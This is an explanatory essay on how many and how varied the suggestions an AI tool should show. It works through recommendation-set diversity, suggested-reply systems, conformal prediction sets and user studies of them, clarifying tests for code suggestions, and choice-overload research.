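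The writers also saw limits to showing many responses. One with more than 30 years' experience thought Luminate was most useful when he was starting from a blank page, and ChatGPT was most useful once he had an idea. Some participants suggested showing one to three responses at first and more on request, and Suh and colleagues included this in their plans for a redesign. People who already know what they want would then not have to look through many responses. But Copilot already works much like this, and as with Copilot, only people who think to ask for the extra responses would see them.

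## The case for showing a few proposals that differ

A programmer who has never heard of logging in by email needs only two proposals to find out about it, as long as the second is an emailed link instead of another password check. Supporters of small, varied sets think a few such differences provide most of the benefit of a long list. They argue that when an AI is unsure what a person wants, its proposals should together cover the likely possibilities, because she will use only the best one.

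Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a person wants type A, say a password check, and a 40% chance that she wants type B, an emailed link. Each proposal of the type she wants has an independent 50% chance of satisfying her, because its details may still be wrong. A proposal of the other type never satisfies her. If the assistant shows three A proposals, the chance that at least one satisfies her is 52.5% (0.6 × (1 − 0.5³)), compared with 65% if it shows two A's and one B (0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) + 0.4 × 0.5).

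Yet the three A's contain more satisfying proposals on average, 0.9 versus 0.8. When she wants type A, she often gets two or three good versions, and the extras don't help her. A designer who judges the assistant by counting good proposals will therefore prefer the worse set.

Variety can also justify a second proposal that would otherwise not be worth reading. The first A satisfies her 30% of the time. A second A raises this by 15 percentage points, and a B raises it by 20. In the earlier example based on Copilot's display rule, a second proposal had to add at least 18 points to be worth checking, so by that standard the B is worth showing and the second A isn't.

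This depends on the assistant being quite unsure which type she wants. If the chance that she wants type A is above 80%, a third proposal of type A adds more than one of type B would.

### Why variety follows from using only one

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, usually treat accuracy and diversity as competing goals. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) traces much of this conflict to how designers measure accuracy. The usual measures give credit for every good item on a list, although a person choosing a film for the evening may watch only one.

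In Peng and colleagues' model, a person wants exactly one type of item. The recommender knows how likely she is to want each type, but not how much she would enjoy any particular item. They illustrate the model with a concern raised by Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix. Suppose someone watches romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. Each romance on the list adds 0.7 times the value of an average film, and each action film adds 0.3 times that value, so a recommender that maximises the list's total value will show only romances.

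The answer changes if she watches only the best film on the list. In this example, the values of films in the genre she wants follow an exponential distribution, with most films middling and a few much better. The best of *a* such films is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a* times as much as an average one. So the first romance adds 0.7, the second 0.35 and the third about 0.23. The first action film adds 0.3, so it ranks above the third romance. A list of ten built this way has seven romances and three action films, matching how often she watches each genre. Steck had proposed this match as a standard for good lists, and here it follows from assuming that she watches only one film.

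If there is room for only two films, though, both should be romances, because 0.35 is more than 0.3. Most of Peng and colleagues' results are about very long lists, so they don't establish what a tool with room for only three proposals should show.

The right mix also depends on how much better the best items are than the ordinary ones. If every film in the right genre has the same fixed chance of satisfying her, a long list should be split evenly between romance and action. If the films' values are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, romances should get about 60% of the places. Under one heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare films are worth far more than the rest, romances should get about 84%, because another romance might be one of those rare films. By this reasoning, variety matters more for code that either works or doesn't than for advertising slogans, because one brilliant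 slogan can be worth more than many decent ones.

The best set of proposals can even include more of a less likely type than of a more likely one. Peng and colleagues point out that grocery stores give ice cream much more space than milk, although more shoppers want milk. Almost any milk will satisfy someone who wants milk, while people are fussier about ice cream.

The same can happen with three email replies. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a person wants to accept an invitation and a 40% chance that she wants to decline it. If she wants to accept, each acceptance has a 90% chance of suiting her, but if she wants to decline, each refusal has only a 30% chance of having the right tone. The first acceptance adds 54 percentage points to the chance that she finds a suitable reply, and a second adds 5.4. The first refusal adds 12 and the second 8.4. The best set of three is therefore one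 acceptance and two refusals.

### Covering what people might want

Price and Messinger (2005), in *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, had already proposed choosing the set in which the person's favourite item has the highest expected value. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, work through an example of theirs with four laptops. One is very fast but has a poor battery, one is slow but has an excellent battery, and two are moderate in both. Half the buyers are video editors, who care only about speed, and half are travelling executives, who care only about battery life.

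| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Average value to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Moderate, slightly faster | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Moderate, slightly longer-lasting | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Long-lasting | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

A seller who can show only one laptop should show a moderate one, because the moderate laptops have the highest average value across buyers. A seller who can show two should show the fast laptop and the long-lasting one, even though each has a lower average than either moderate laptop. Every buyer then gets a laptop worth 1 to her, whereas showing both moderate laptops would give her one worth 0.6.

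Viappiani and Boutilier stress that variety in this sense depends on what buyers might want, but many recommenders measure it by product features instead. The two measures can give widely different results. Ten login functions in ten programming languages have very different features, but if the website runs on only one of those languages, nine of them are useless to the programmer.

An AI may not know which features matter to a person, and the person may not have thought about them either. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes someone who asks a shopping tool for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The closest matches are probably all standard models with 14-inch screens that weigh about three kilograms. If she sees only these, she may never realise that she could have asked for something lighter. Viappiani and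 colleagues therefore show some of the best matches together with suggestions that might bring out preferences she hasn't stated.

The AI also learns from the person's choice. If a buyer picks the fast laptop, the seller learns that she is probably an editor and can make better suggestions next time. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that under fairly general assumptions the best set to recommend is also the best question to ask, so a tool doesn't have to trade one off against the other.

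Their later paper gives the proof. Suppose a tool shows a buyer two laptops only to learn from her answer. After each possible answer, the tool would recommend one particular laptop. It could instead skip the question and show her those recommendations straight away. If she reliably picks the one she likes best, she does at least as well as she would have by answering the question first. So no set can be worth more as a question than the best set is worth as a recommendation.

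The result covers only the next question, and it is weaker if people make errors when choosing. Under one common model of those errors, the best set of recommendations is only close to the best question to ask. Still, the result means that a tool can often offer useful proposals and learn about the person at the same time, without a separate round of questions.

### How many, how similar and how hard to judge

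The examples so far have used distinct types, but real proposals usually overlap, and people make mistakes when they compare them. A simple statistical model can include both the overlap and the mistakes.

Suppose the AI shows k proposals, and the quality of each, as the person would judge it with unlimited time, follows a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the qualities of any two proposals is r. If r is close to 1, the proposals are near-duplicates, and a person who dislikes one will probably dislike them all. If r is 0, her opinion of one doesn't help predict her opinion of the others.

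The quality of each proposal then has two parts, one that it shares with the rest of the set and one of its own. The shared part has a variance of r, and choosing can't improve it because it is the same for every proposal. The individual part has a variance of 1 − r, and so a standard deviation of √(1 − r). If she always picks the best proposal, its quality exceeds the average by

√(1 − r) · m(k),

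where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Each further draw adds less than the one before.

Now suppose she judges each proposal with an independent error whose standard deviation is t. The differences she sees come partly from quality and partly from her own errors, and their standard deviation is √(1 − r + t²). The proposal that looks best to her appears to beat the average by m(k) times that amount. Only a fraction of the apparent lead, (1 − r)/(1 − r + t²), is real. Multiplying the two gives her actual gain:

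(1 − r)/√(1 − r + t²) · m(k).

Choosing from three fairly different proposals (r = 0.2) gains 0.76 if she judges perfectly and 0.50 if her errors vary as much as the proposals' quality does (t = 1). Choosing from ten near-duplicates (r = 0.9) gains only 0.49 and 0.15. So the three varied proposals are better even before counting the time she spends reading. Her errors widen the gap in relative terms because they easily hide small differences in quality.

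Reading proposals also takes effort. The table shows the gain at t = 1 after subtracting 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation of quality, for each proposal she reads after the first.

| Set size | Net gain, varied set (r = 0.2) | Net gain, similar set (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 | −0.29 |

The best size is four for the varied set and one for the similar set. The best number of proposals to show therefore depends on how different they are. A designer who tests a tool with near-duplicates might conclude that people want only one proposal, when they actually want less repetition.

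The exact number four means little, since three proposals do almost as well and the penalty of 0.1 for reading each extra proposal is made up for illustration. If the penalty is 0.2, the best varied set has only two proposals. If it stays at 0.1 but her errors are twice as large, the best varied set has three.

### What variety may cost

Showing varied proposals usually means leaving out some of the AI's highest-ranked ones, so the average quality of the set may fall. In the model, three varied proposals gain 0.50 standard deviations at t = 1 and three near-duplicates gain 0.08, so the varied set can be up to 0.42 standard deviations worse on average and still give a better result. That is roughly the difference between a typical proposal and one that is better than only a third of the others. If the person's errors are three times as large, the margin shrinks to 0.19.

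In the example with types A and B, the different proposal can be even weaker and still be worth showing. Once the assistant has shown two A's, a third adds 7.5 percentage points. A single B adds more than that if it satisfies at least 19% of the people who want type B, even though each A satisfies 50% of the people who want type A. If the B satisfies fewer than 19%, the third A is the better choice.

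These margins assume that varied proposals are no harder to judge than similar ones, but they may well be harder. Two password checks differ in a few lines, while comparing a password check with an emailed link means weighing security against convenience. Still, the extra difficulty would have to be large to reverse the result. Even if the person judged three near-duplicates perfectly, three varied proposals would do better until her errors in judging them reached about 2.4 standard deviations.

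The statistical model also assumes that all the proposals are equally good on average. Under this assumption, a further proposal never lowers the quality of her choice, however badly she judges, and its only drawback is the time it takes. Adding worse proposals, however, can lower the quality of her choice. Viappiani and Boutilier consider a person who picks each inferior item by mistake with some small fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, a video editor who sees the fast laptop and the long-lasting one gets an average value of 0.905. If the seller adds the two moderate laptops, she has more chances to choose wrongly and her average falls to 0.815.

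That is a rather crude model of mistakes, because people are less likely to confuse a superb laptop with a terrible one than two that are nearly equal. Viappiani and Boutilier also analyse a model in which the chance of error falls as the gap in value grows. Mistakes then lose little value when the gap is small and are rare when it is large, so the average loss is greatest in between, at a gap where a person choosing between two items picks the worse one about 22% of the time. This is moderately reassuring for varied sets, whose proposals often differ a lot in value to any one person.

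The most questionable assumption is that the AI knows how likely each aim is. Suppose an assistant is 85% sure that the programmer wants a password check, but the true chance is 60%. It will show her three password checks and satisfy her 52.5% of the time, whereas a less confident assistant would have satisfied her 65% of the time. And if the assistant's list of possibilities leaves out emailed links, no calculation will add them. Even when the set looks varied, the AI's power to decide which differences appear is a problem.

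The argument also depends on her using only one proposal. If she combines pieces of several, as some programmers did with Copilot's panel, a second good password check may be worth having.

### Choosing the set

Finding the exact best set is slow because each proposal's value depends on the others. There are 161,700 ways to choose three proposals from 100 candidates, and the number grows rapidly with the size of the set. Price and Messinger showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

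The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which adds one proposal at a time, each time picking the one that improves the current set most. In the example with types A and B, it first picks an A, which adds 30 percentage points. Next it picks a B, which adds 20, while a second A would add 15. Then it picks a second A, which adds 15, while a second B would add 10. The result, two As and one B, is the best set of three.

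The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best set. With the four laptops, it starts with a moderate one, because that is the best single recommendation, and can't remove it later. It then adds whichever extreme laptop helps most, which gives a pair worth 0.8 on average instead of 1. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if people choose without error, a greedy pair achieves at least 75% of the best possible value, a greedy set of three achieves at least 70%, and larger sets never fall below about 63%.

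The guarantee holds because each item adds less as the set grows. This also makes the algorithm faster. An item can't add more to a larger set than it did to a smaller one, so the program can skip items that added little before without recalculating their value. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) report that choosing a set from 506 items took two days with the exact method and less than a second with the greedy one.

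All of this requires an estimate of what people might want. Many systems use a simpler rule called maximal marginal relevance, which needs only a relevance score for each candidate and a measure of how similar any two are. It also builds the set one item at a time, and it gives each candidate a score of

β · relevance − (1 − β) · similarity to the items already chosen,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Suppose the set already contains one acceptance of an invitation. A second acceptance has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first, while a refusal has a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1. At β = 0.5 the refusal wins, by 0.20 to −0.05. At β = 0.8 the second acceptance wins, by 0.49 to 0.38. The formula itself gives no reason to prefer either value of β, so designers have to find one by testing.

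*DUM* (Ashkan, Kveton and colleagues, 2014) avoids this parameter. Its method ranks the candidates by quality, goes down the list and keeps an item only if it adds something new, such as a genre that none of the items already kept covers. In one example, a person wants either action or comedy, and the system doesn't know which. The action films *Inception* and *Spider-Man 2* score 0.8 and 0.7, and the comedy *Grown Ups 2* scores 0.5. The method keeps *Inception*, skips *Spider-Man 2* and keeps *Grown Ups 2*.

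If the candidates also include an *Indiana Jones* film that counts as both action and comedy and scores 0.9, the method recommends that film alone. This seems right, since variety is useful only for covering different wants, and this film covers both. With the laptops, by contrast, the compromises served nobody well.

However, the method counts a genre as covered after one film, so it would show one A and one B and then stop, although a second A would add another 15 percentage points. It also doesn't account for how likely each mood is, so an aim held by one person in a hundred gets a place just as an aim held by half of them does. Ashkan and colleagues allow for other measures of variety that give more places to a person's main interests, but then the designer has to choose the measure.

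### Rules for suggested replies

In its early form, Google's Smart Reply suggested three replies, each with a different intent. It grouped possible replies by intent, such as thanking someone or turning down an invitation, then went down its ranking and skipped any reply whose intent matched one it had already chosen.

That still left too many positive replies, because the underlying model had a strong tendency towards them. Google therefore added a rule that put a negative reply in third place if the top two replies included a positive one and none of the top three was negative. When an email asked whether the recipient could join a meeting the next day, Smart Reply offered two acceptances and one refusal, the same mix as in the example with types A and B. But the two acceptances, "Sure, I'll be there" and "Yes, I can", meant nearly the same thing, so grouping by intent hadn't removed all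 near-duplicates. A question about the time of the meeting might have been more useful.

Microsoft had the same problem with suggested replies in Skype. In *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi (2019) give the example of a message proposing lunch. A system might suggest "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok", but they wanted replies more like "Sure", "Sorry I can't" and "What time?"

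Skype's existing system picked the 15 best matches from about 30,000 stock replies and merged those that differed only in punctuation, contractions or synonyms. It also merged replies that were one word apart, unless the difference was a negation, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning. Deb and colleagues also tried a faster version of maximal marginal relevance, which compares each candidate with all the others at once instead of with those already chosen. But if most of the candidates are acceptances and two are nearly identical refusals, both refusals score highly because they differ from most of the others, so the merging step has to remove the duplicate.

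Neither rule identifies the different things people might mean to say. Deb and colleagues couldn't label these intents by hand, because privacy rules kept them from reading the conversations, and each message in their data came with only one reply. They instead trained a model to treat the intent behind a reply as a hidden variable. To suggest replies, the model draws many random values of this variable, estimates the reply each would lead to, and gives a vote to the closest stock reply. The system then shows the three replies with the most votes. Drawing many values takes time, so the system first narrows the stock replies to a short list of relevant ones, and it can use marginal relevance to keep that list varied.

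In offline tests, the new system increased diversity by 30 to 40% over the existing one, but human judges considered slightly more of its replies wrong for the message. Skype users clicked on suggestions 5% more often when Microsoft tried the new system with them, so the added variety seems to have been worth the small loss in quality.

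## The case for letting the number follow the uncertainty

Microsoft's system for Skype suggested three replies to every message, whether the message had one obvious answer or six plausible ones. Supporters of a variable number think any fixed number will often be wrong. They would let the number depend on the tool's confidence, much as Copilot's display rule determines whether it shows one suggestion or none.

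Suppose half the messages a person receives are clear. For these, the most likely reply is the one she wants 95% of the time, the second most likely 3% of the time, and the third 2%. The other half are unclear, and their four most likely replies have chances of 40%, 30%, 25% and 5% of being the one she wants. If the tool always shows two replies, they include the one she wants 84% of the time. If it shows one reply for each clear message and three for each unclear one, the figure rises to 95%, and she still reads two replies per message on average.

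This only works if the tool can tell clear messages from unclear ones. Most AI models that choose among fixed answers attach a probability to each, but these probabilities are often inaccurate. Statisticians have developed a method for choosing how many answers to show that works even when these probabilities are wrong.

### How a prediction set works

A *prediction set* is a set of answers whose size varies from case to case so that it contains the right answer at a chosen average rate, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which needs a trained model and some past cases with known answers that the model didn't see in training.

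Suppose a clinic has a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, and 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses. The clinic then takes three steps:

1. For each past case, it looks up the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. The result is the case's error score. If the model gave the right diagnosis a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30.
2. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.85.
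3. For each new patient, it scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and shows the doctor those that score 0.85 or less. These are the diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient's five possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the doctor sees the first two. If the top diagnosis has a probability of 0.93, she sees only that one. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, she sees four.

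If the new patient is like the past ones, the error score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the clinic sorts it with the 99 old scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, where it is no larger than the 90th old score. The set includes every diagnosis that scores up to that cut-off, so it has a 90% chance of containing the true one.

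The argument doesn't depend on the model being accurate. A worse model produces higher error scores on the past cases, which loosen the cut-off and make the sets longer. A set of all five diagnoses would always contain the right one, so a high rate of containing the right diagnosis doesn't by itself make a set useful.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients and may not hold for an individual patient. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the set of two in the example has only an 80% chance of containing the right diagnosis (0.55 + 0.25). The average can also hide differences between groups. If one group makes up four-fifths of patients, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of that group but only 70% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 90%.

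Hullman, Wu and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that applied researchers sometimes overlook this and describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee the rate for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. Designers can get closer to a guarantee for each group they name in advance, but they need more data. The guarantee can also fail if new patients differ from past ones, for example because the clinic has started to treat a different population. With only 99 past cases, the long-run rate is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%.

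Hullman and colleagues mainly object that a set doesn't show how credible each answer in it is, so the doctor has to find her own way of choosing. The cut-off also doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose the diagnosis with a 12% probability is melanoma, and missing a melanoma does fifty times as much harm as an unnecessary test. The test is worthwhile if the chance of melanoma is above 2%, but the set leaves melanoma out. A doctor who saw accurate probabilities for all five diagnoses would order the test.

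Near-duplicates cause a different problem when the answers are texts or programs. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.14 to each of six versions of a password check and 0.16 to an emailed login link. With a cut-off of 0.15, the set contains only the emailed link, although the password checks have a combined probability of 0.84. The designer must therefore group answers by what they do before counting them. She also needs past cases with a known right answer, which are easier to find for diagnoses than for login functions.

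### People deciding with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether varying the number of answers shown helps people. The researchers randomly assigned 450 paid participants to one of three tasks: recognising objects shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw prediction sets, which varied in size. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

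The prediction sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 answers for objects, 2.5 for emotions and 1.8 for names. In all three tasks, people who saw them were more accurate than those who saw three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. They weren't consistently faster, perhaps because a set is one more thing to read.

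The experiment can't fully separate the benefit of varying the number of answers from that of showing fewer. A further test suggests that single-answer sets matter most. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with slightly longer prediction sets, averaging 2.8 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but fewer sets contained a single answer, and people did best on those.

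The advantage was also larger with a better model. When Cresswell and colleagues compared a weak and a strong model on the object task, the strong one made prediction sets much more helpful but improved the top-three lists less. More of its prediction sets contained only one answer, while the lists always had three, however confident the model was. So as models improve, a system that varies the number of proposals will probably often show just one on tasks like these.

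In the emotion and name tasks, though, the model's top answer was more accurate than people with any kind of help. It was right 67.2% of the time on emotions. If only accuracy mattered, it would have been better to use the model's top answer without involving people. Sets are more useful when the person knows something the model doesn't. In the object task, people with prediction sets beat the model overall, and for some kinds of object, such as backpacks and candles, they beat both the model and people working alone.

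Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the set they are shown. They had 2,751 people make 194,407 judgements about which of 16 categories a distorted photograph belonged to. Working alone, people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. One version of the system required people to pick from the set, while the other also let them choose "Other" and name a different category. People who had to pick from the set were consistently more accurate across the cut-offs worth using, so those who could choose "Other" apparently couldn't tell reliably when the right answer was missing.

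The study also offers a way to choose the cut-off by how well people do with it, instead of fixing a rate such as 90% in advance. Trying every cut-off on many people would be slow, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a person who picks the right answer from a set of four would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, and that a person who misses it in a set of four would also have missed it in a larger one. Each judgement then gives information about at least half of the cut-offs not yet tried. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual judgement, but on average people did better with smaller sets that contained the right answer, except on very easy pictures.

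Someone who would have been right alone will be wrong if they must choose from a set that leaves out the right answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure how often this happens. Suppose people get 760 of 1,000 pictures right alone and 880 right with the sets. If the sets leave out the right answer for 40 pictures, and people would have got 15 of those right alone, the system has harmed 1.5% of decisions even though accuracy has risen by 12 percentage points.

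Under the same kind of assumption, a designer can estimate this harm from people's unaided judgements before anyone uses the system. In tests on the distorted photographs, every cut-off that restricted people's choice caused some harm. When Straitouri and colleagues limited the harm to 1%, the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy exceeded that limit. Whether the extra accuracy justifies the harm depends on the task, but their measure treats all mistakes as equally bad. A hospital may reasonably object to a system that makes doctors miss diagnoses they would otherwise have made, even if it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

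The benefits can also be unequal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that prediction sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups than for others in two of three tasks. In one of them, people gained less on the groups labelled "older" and "unknown", for which the model was less accurate. The researchers also tested a rule meant to protect such groups, which makes every group's sets equally likely to contain the right answer. Under this rule, people sometimes did worse on these groups than with no help. This is probably because the sets must be longer to reach the same rate where the model is less accurate, and longer sets help people less.

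These participants were mostly members of the public doing tasks with a short list of possible answers. For evidence from medicine, Straitouri and colleagues cite a study of a Google tool that uses prediction sets to help diagnose skin conditions. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases, but it's unclear how much varying the number of suggestions contributed.

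### Saying more or looking at more

When an AI is unsure what a person wants, the person can look at more proposals or tell the AI more. Suppose a shopper asks for headphones without mentioning price, style or size, and each has three possible values. There are 27 combinations. If she states a price range, 9 remain, and if she also describes the style, 3 remain. Each detail takes some effort to put into words, but it cuts the number of combinations by two-thirds.

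Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model this tradeoff with two costs. The communication cost is proportional to the amount of information in the shopper's message. The search cost is proportional to the logarithm of the number of recommendations, so going from one to two adds as much search cost as going from eight to sixteen. Products and preferences are directions in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. A product is worth 1 to the shopper if it matches her preference exactly, and a random product is worth about 0 on average. In the model, she always recognises the best product on the list.

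The best balance depends on how the AI draws up the list. With *posterior sampling*, it works out from her message what she might want and draws each recommendation at random from those possibilities, much as a language model does by default. Suppose there are many features, and her message matches her true preference with a value of 0.7. A random draw also matches her message at about 0.7, but its errors are unrelated to those in the message, so a single recommendation is worth only about 0.49 to her (0.7 × 0.7). Recommending the product she described would be worth 0.7.

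*Tilted sampling* reduces this loss by keeping recommendations closer to the message than random draws would be. A single recommendation follows the message exactly. As the list grows, the AI gives the message less weight so that the list covers more of what she left unsaid.

With posterior sampling, a person does best by sending a partial message and getting several recommendations when communicating takes sufficiently less effort than searching. If communicating takes too much effort, she should say nothing and browse. If it takes very little, she should describe what she wants in detail and get one recommendation. Combining communication and search is much better than relying on either alone only in a narrow range, where communicating takes somewhat less effort than searching but the two are still comparable.

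With tilted sampling and many features, combining them never pays. Dong and colleagues' formulas reduce the value of the best recommendation to

√(1 − e^(−2(A + S))),

where A is the information in the message per feature and S is the logarithm of the number of recommendations, also divided by the number of features. Only the sum of A and S matters, so she should rely entirely on whichever is cheaper. In this model, answering one evenly balanced yes-or-no question about her preferences is worth as much as doubling the list.

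That all-or-nothing result depends heavily on the assumption that search effort grows logarithmically with the number of products. If every product instead takes the same time to examine, going from eight to sixteen adds eight times as much work as going from one to two. In that case, a short list combined with a fairly detailed message could well be best, even with tilted sampling.

Dong and colleagues give an example with 15 features in which the best number of recommendations is also 15. Their formula for this number is e^(αd), where d is the number of features and α depends on the two costs. They report an α of 0.15, but that gives about 9 recommendations, and a list of 15 would need an α of about 0.18. The example also relies on costs they consider plausible, not on measurements of real shoppers.

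The model's broader lesson holds whatever the exact number. Someone who is window shopping can't yet describe what she wants, so she benefits from a long list. Someone who asks an AI for a long research report won't want to read several versions, so Dong and colleagues suggest she put her effort into the request. The same presumably applies to someone reviewing a coding agent's changes across many files.

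### Asking a question that separates the candidates

A person may not know which details to mention until she sees where the candidates differ. The AI can compare them and ask her about the differences. If each yes-or-no question splits the remaining candidates evenly, seven questions are enough to reduce 100 candidates to one. TiCoder aims for such splits with the small tests it shows programmers.

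In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, 15 programmers each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had five suggestions, four of them faulty. The basic assistant showed all five. The second first presented two tests and asked whether the correct program should pass them. The third gave only the input of each test and asked the programmer for the correct output. Programmers who answered correctly had three or four suggestions left to read.

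| | All five suggestions | After pass-or-fail questions | After supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both reductions in mental load. The improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not.

Having fewer suggestions to read probably explains only part of the gain. A random pick is right 20% of the time with five suggestions, 25% with four and 33% with three. The tests also gave programmers concrete examples to help them think about the task. One task involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and people without tests struggled even to ask what this meant until they made up their own example.

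Questions also add a risk, because a mistaken answer removes every correct program. In one test, the correct answer was 0, the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6 when counting from 0. Everyone who saw this answer in the test accepted it, but when programmers had to supply the answer themselves, half of them wrote 3. The risk grows with each question. Someone who answers each question correctly 95% of the time gets five in a row right only 77% of the time. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that people can skip a question.

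They also tested TiCoder on two sets of programming problems, using a reference solution instead of a person to answer its questions. After up to five answers, the top suggestion was right about 46 percentage points more often on average. This is a best case, because a person might misunderstand some questions. The models were also much weaker than today's, which would get many of these small problems right at the first attempt, leaving less for questions to improve. But when a request is ambiguous, even a perfect programmer would have to ask what the person meant.

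### Showing every option near the top

TiCoder narrows the set by asking the person questions. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) would let the person ask the questions instead. He thinks that when an AI recommends one answer, people tend either to fixate on it or to ignore it, and that explaining the recommendation doesn't reliably help. His alternative, *evaluative AI*, highlights the plausible options without recommending one. The person chooses which to examine and sees the evidence for and against each.

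A system can show every option whose probability is within a fixed margin of the most likely one's, perhaps without showing the probabilities. With a margin of 0.35, the earlier example with a top diagnosis at 0.55 would again produce a set of two, because only one other diagnosis has a probability of at least 0.20. If the probabilities were 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the set would include all five. The number still follows the uncertainty, but this method doesn't guarantee how often the set contains the right answer.

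Miller illustrates the idea with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, location on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. This partly answers Hullman and colleagues' objection, because it gives the doctor reasons to prefer one option in the set over another.

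*Explainable AI is Dead* proposes a design but doesn't test it, and related research gives it mixed support. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about all the options did little better. Those who did best quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. The study supports showing the evidence against each option more than it supports showing several options.

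People may also ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations. Miller concedes this and doubts that his design would reduce mental load. He recommends it for fairly infrequent decisions with considerable stakes, when the person has time to explore. A doctor examining a suspicious mole might well use it, unlike a programmer waiting for the next line of code.

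## Whether a larger number of options does harm

The four views first disagree about whether extra options harm the person choosing. In the statistical model of varied proposals, an extra proposal of equal quality takes time to read but never makes the result worse. Psychologists have studied a stronger possibility, *choice overload*, in which having too many options leads to a worse choice, lower satisfaction or no choice at all.

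### Jam and chocolate

The best-known evidence comes from a study published in 2000 by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in a Californian supermarket with either 6 or 24 jams and gave everyone who came to it a coupon for a dollar off. The review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* reports that 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one, but only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. This means that about 2% of all passers-by bought jam from the large display, compared with about 12% from the small one.

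Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder, and they rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with 6. At the end, 12% of those with 30 took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, while 48% of those with 6 did.

Later researchers had trouble repeating these results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes a jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket that found practically no difference between offering 6 jams and offering 24. Attempts with chocolates and jelly beans found no harm either.

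### An average of zero

Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined all the experiments they could find, published or not. The 50 experiments had 5,036 participants and gave 63 comparisons between a small and a large set, because some tested several conditions. For each comparison, they calculated how much worse the outcome was with the large set, in standard deviations, so a positive number means the large set did harm. The outcome was usually satisfaction or whether people chose anything.

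The average effect was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so the number of options made almost no difference on average. But the results varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effects have a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those effects follow a bell curve, a larger set does at least 0.2 standard deviations of harm in about 30% of situations and at least that much good in about 26%. Most of this variation disappeared, though, when the researchers left out the six highest and six lowest results, while the average stayed near zero.

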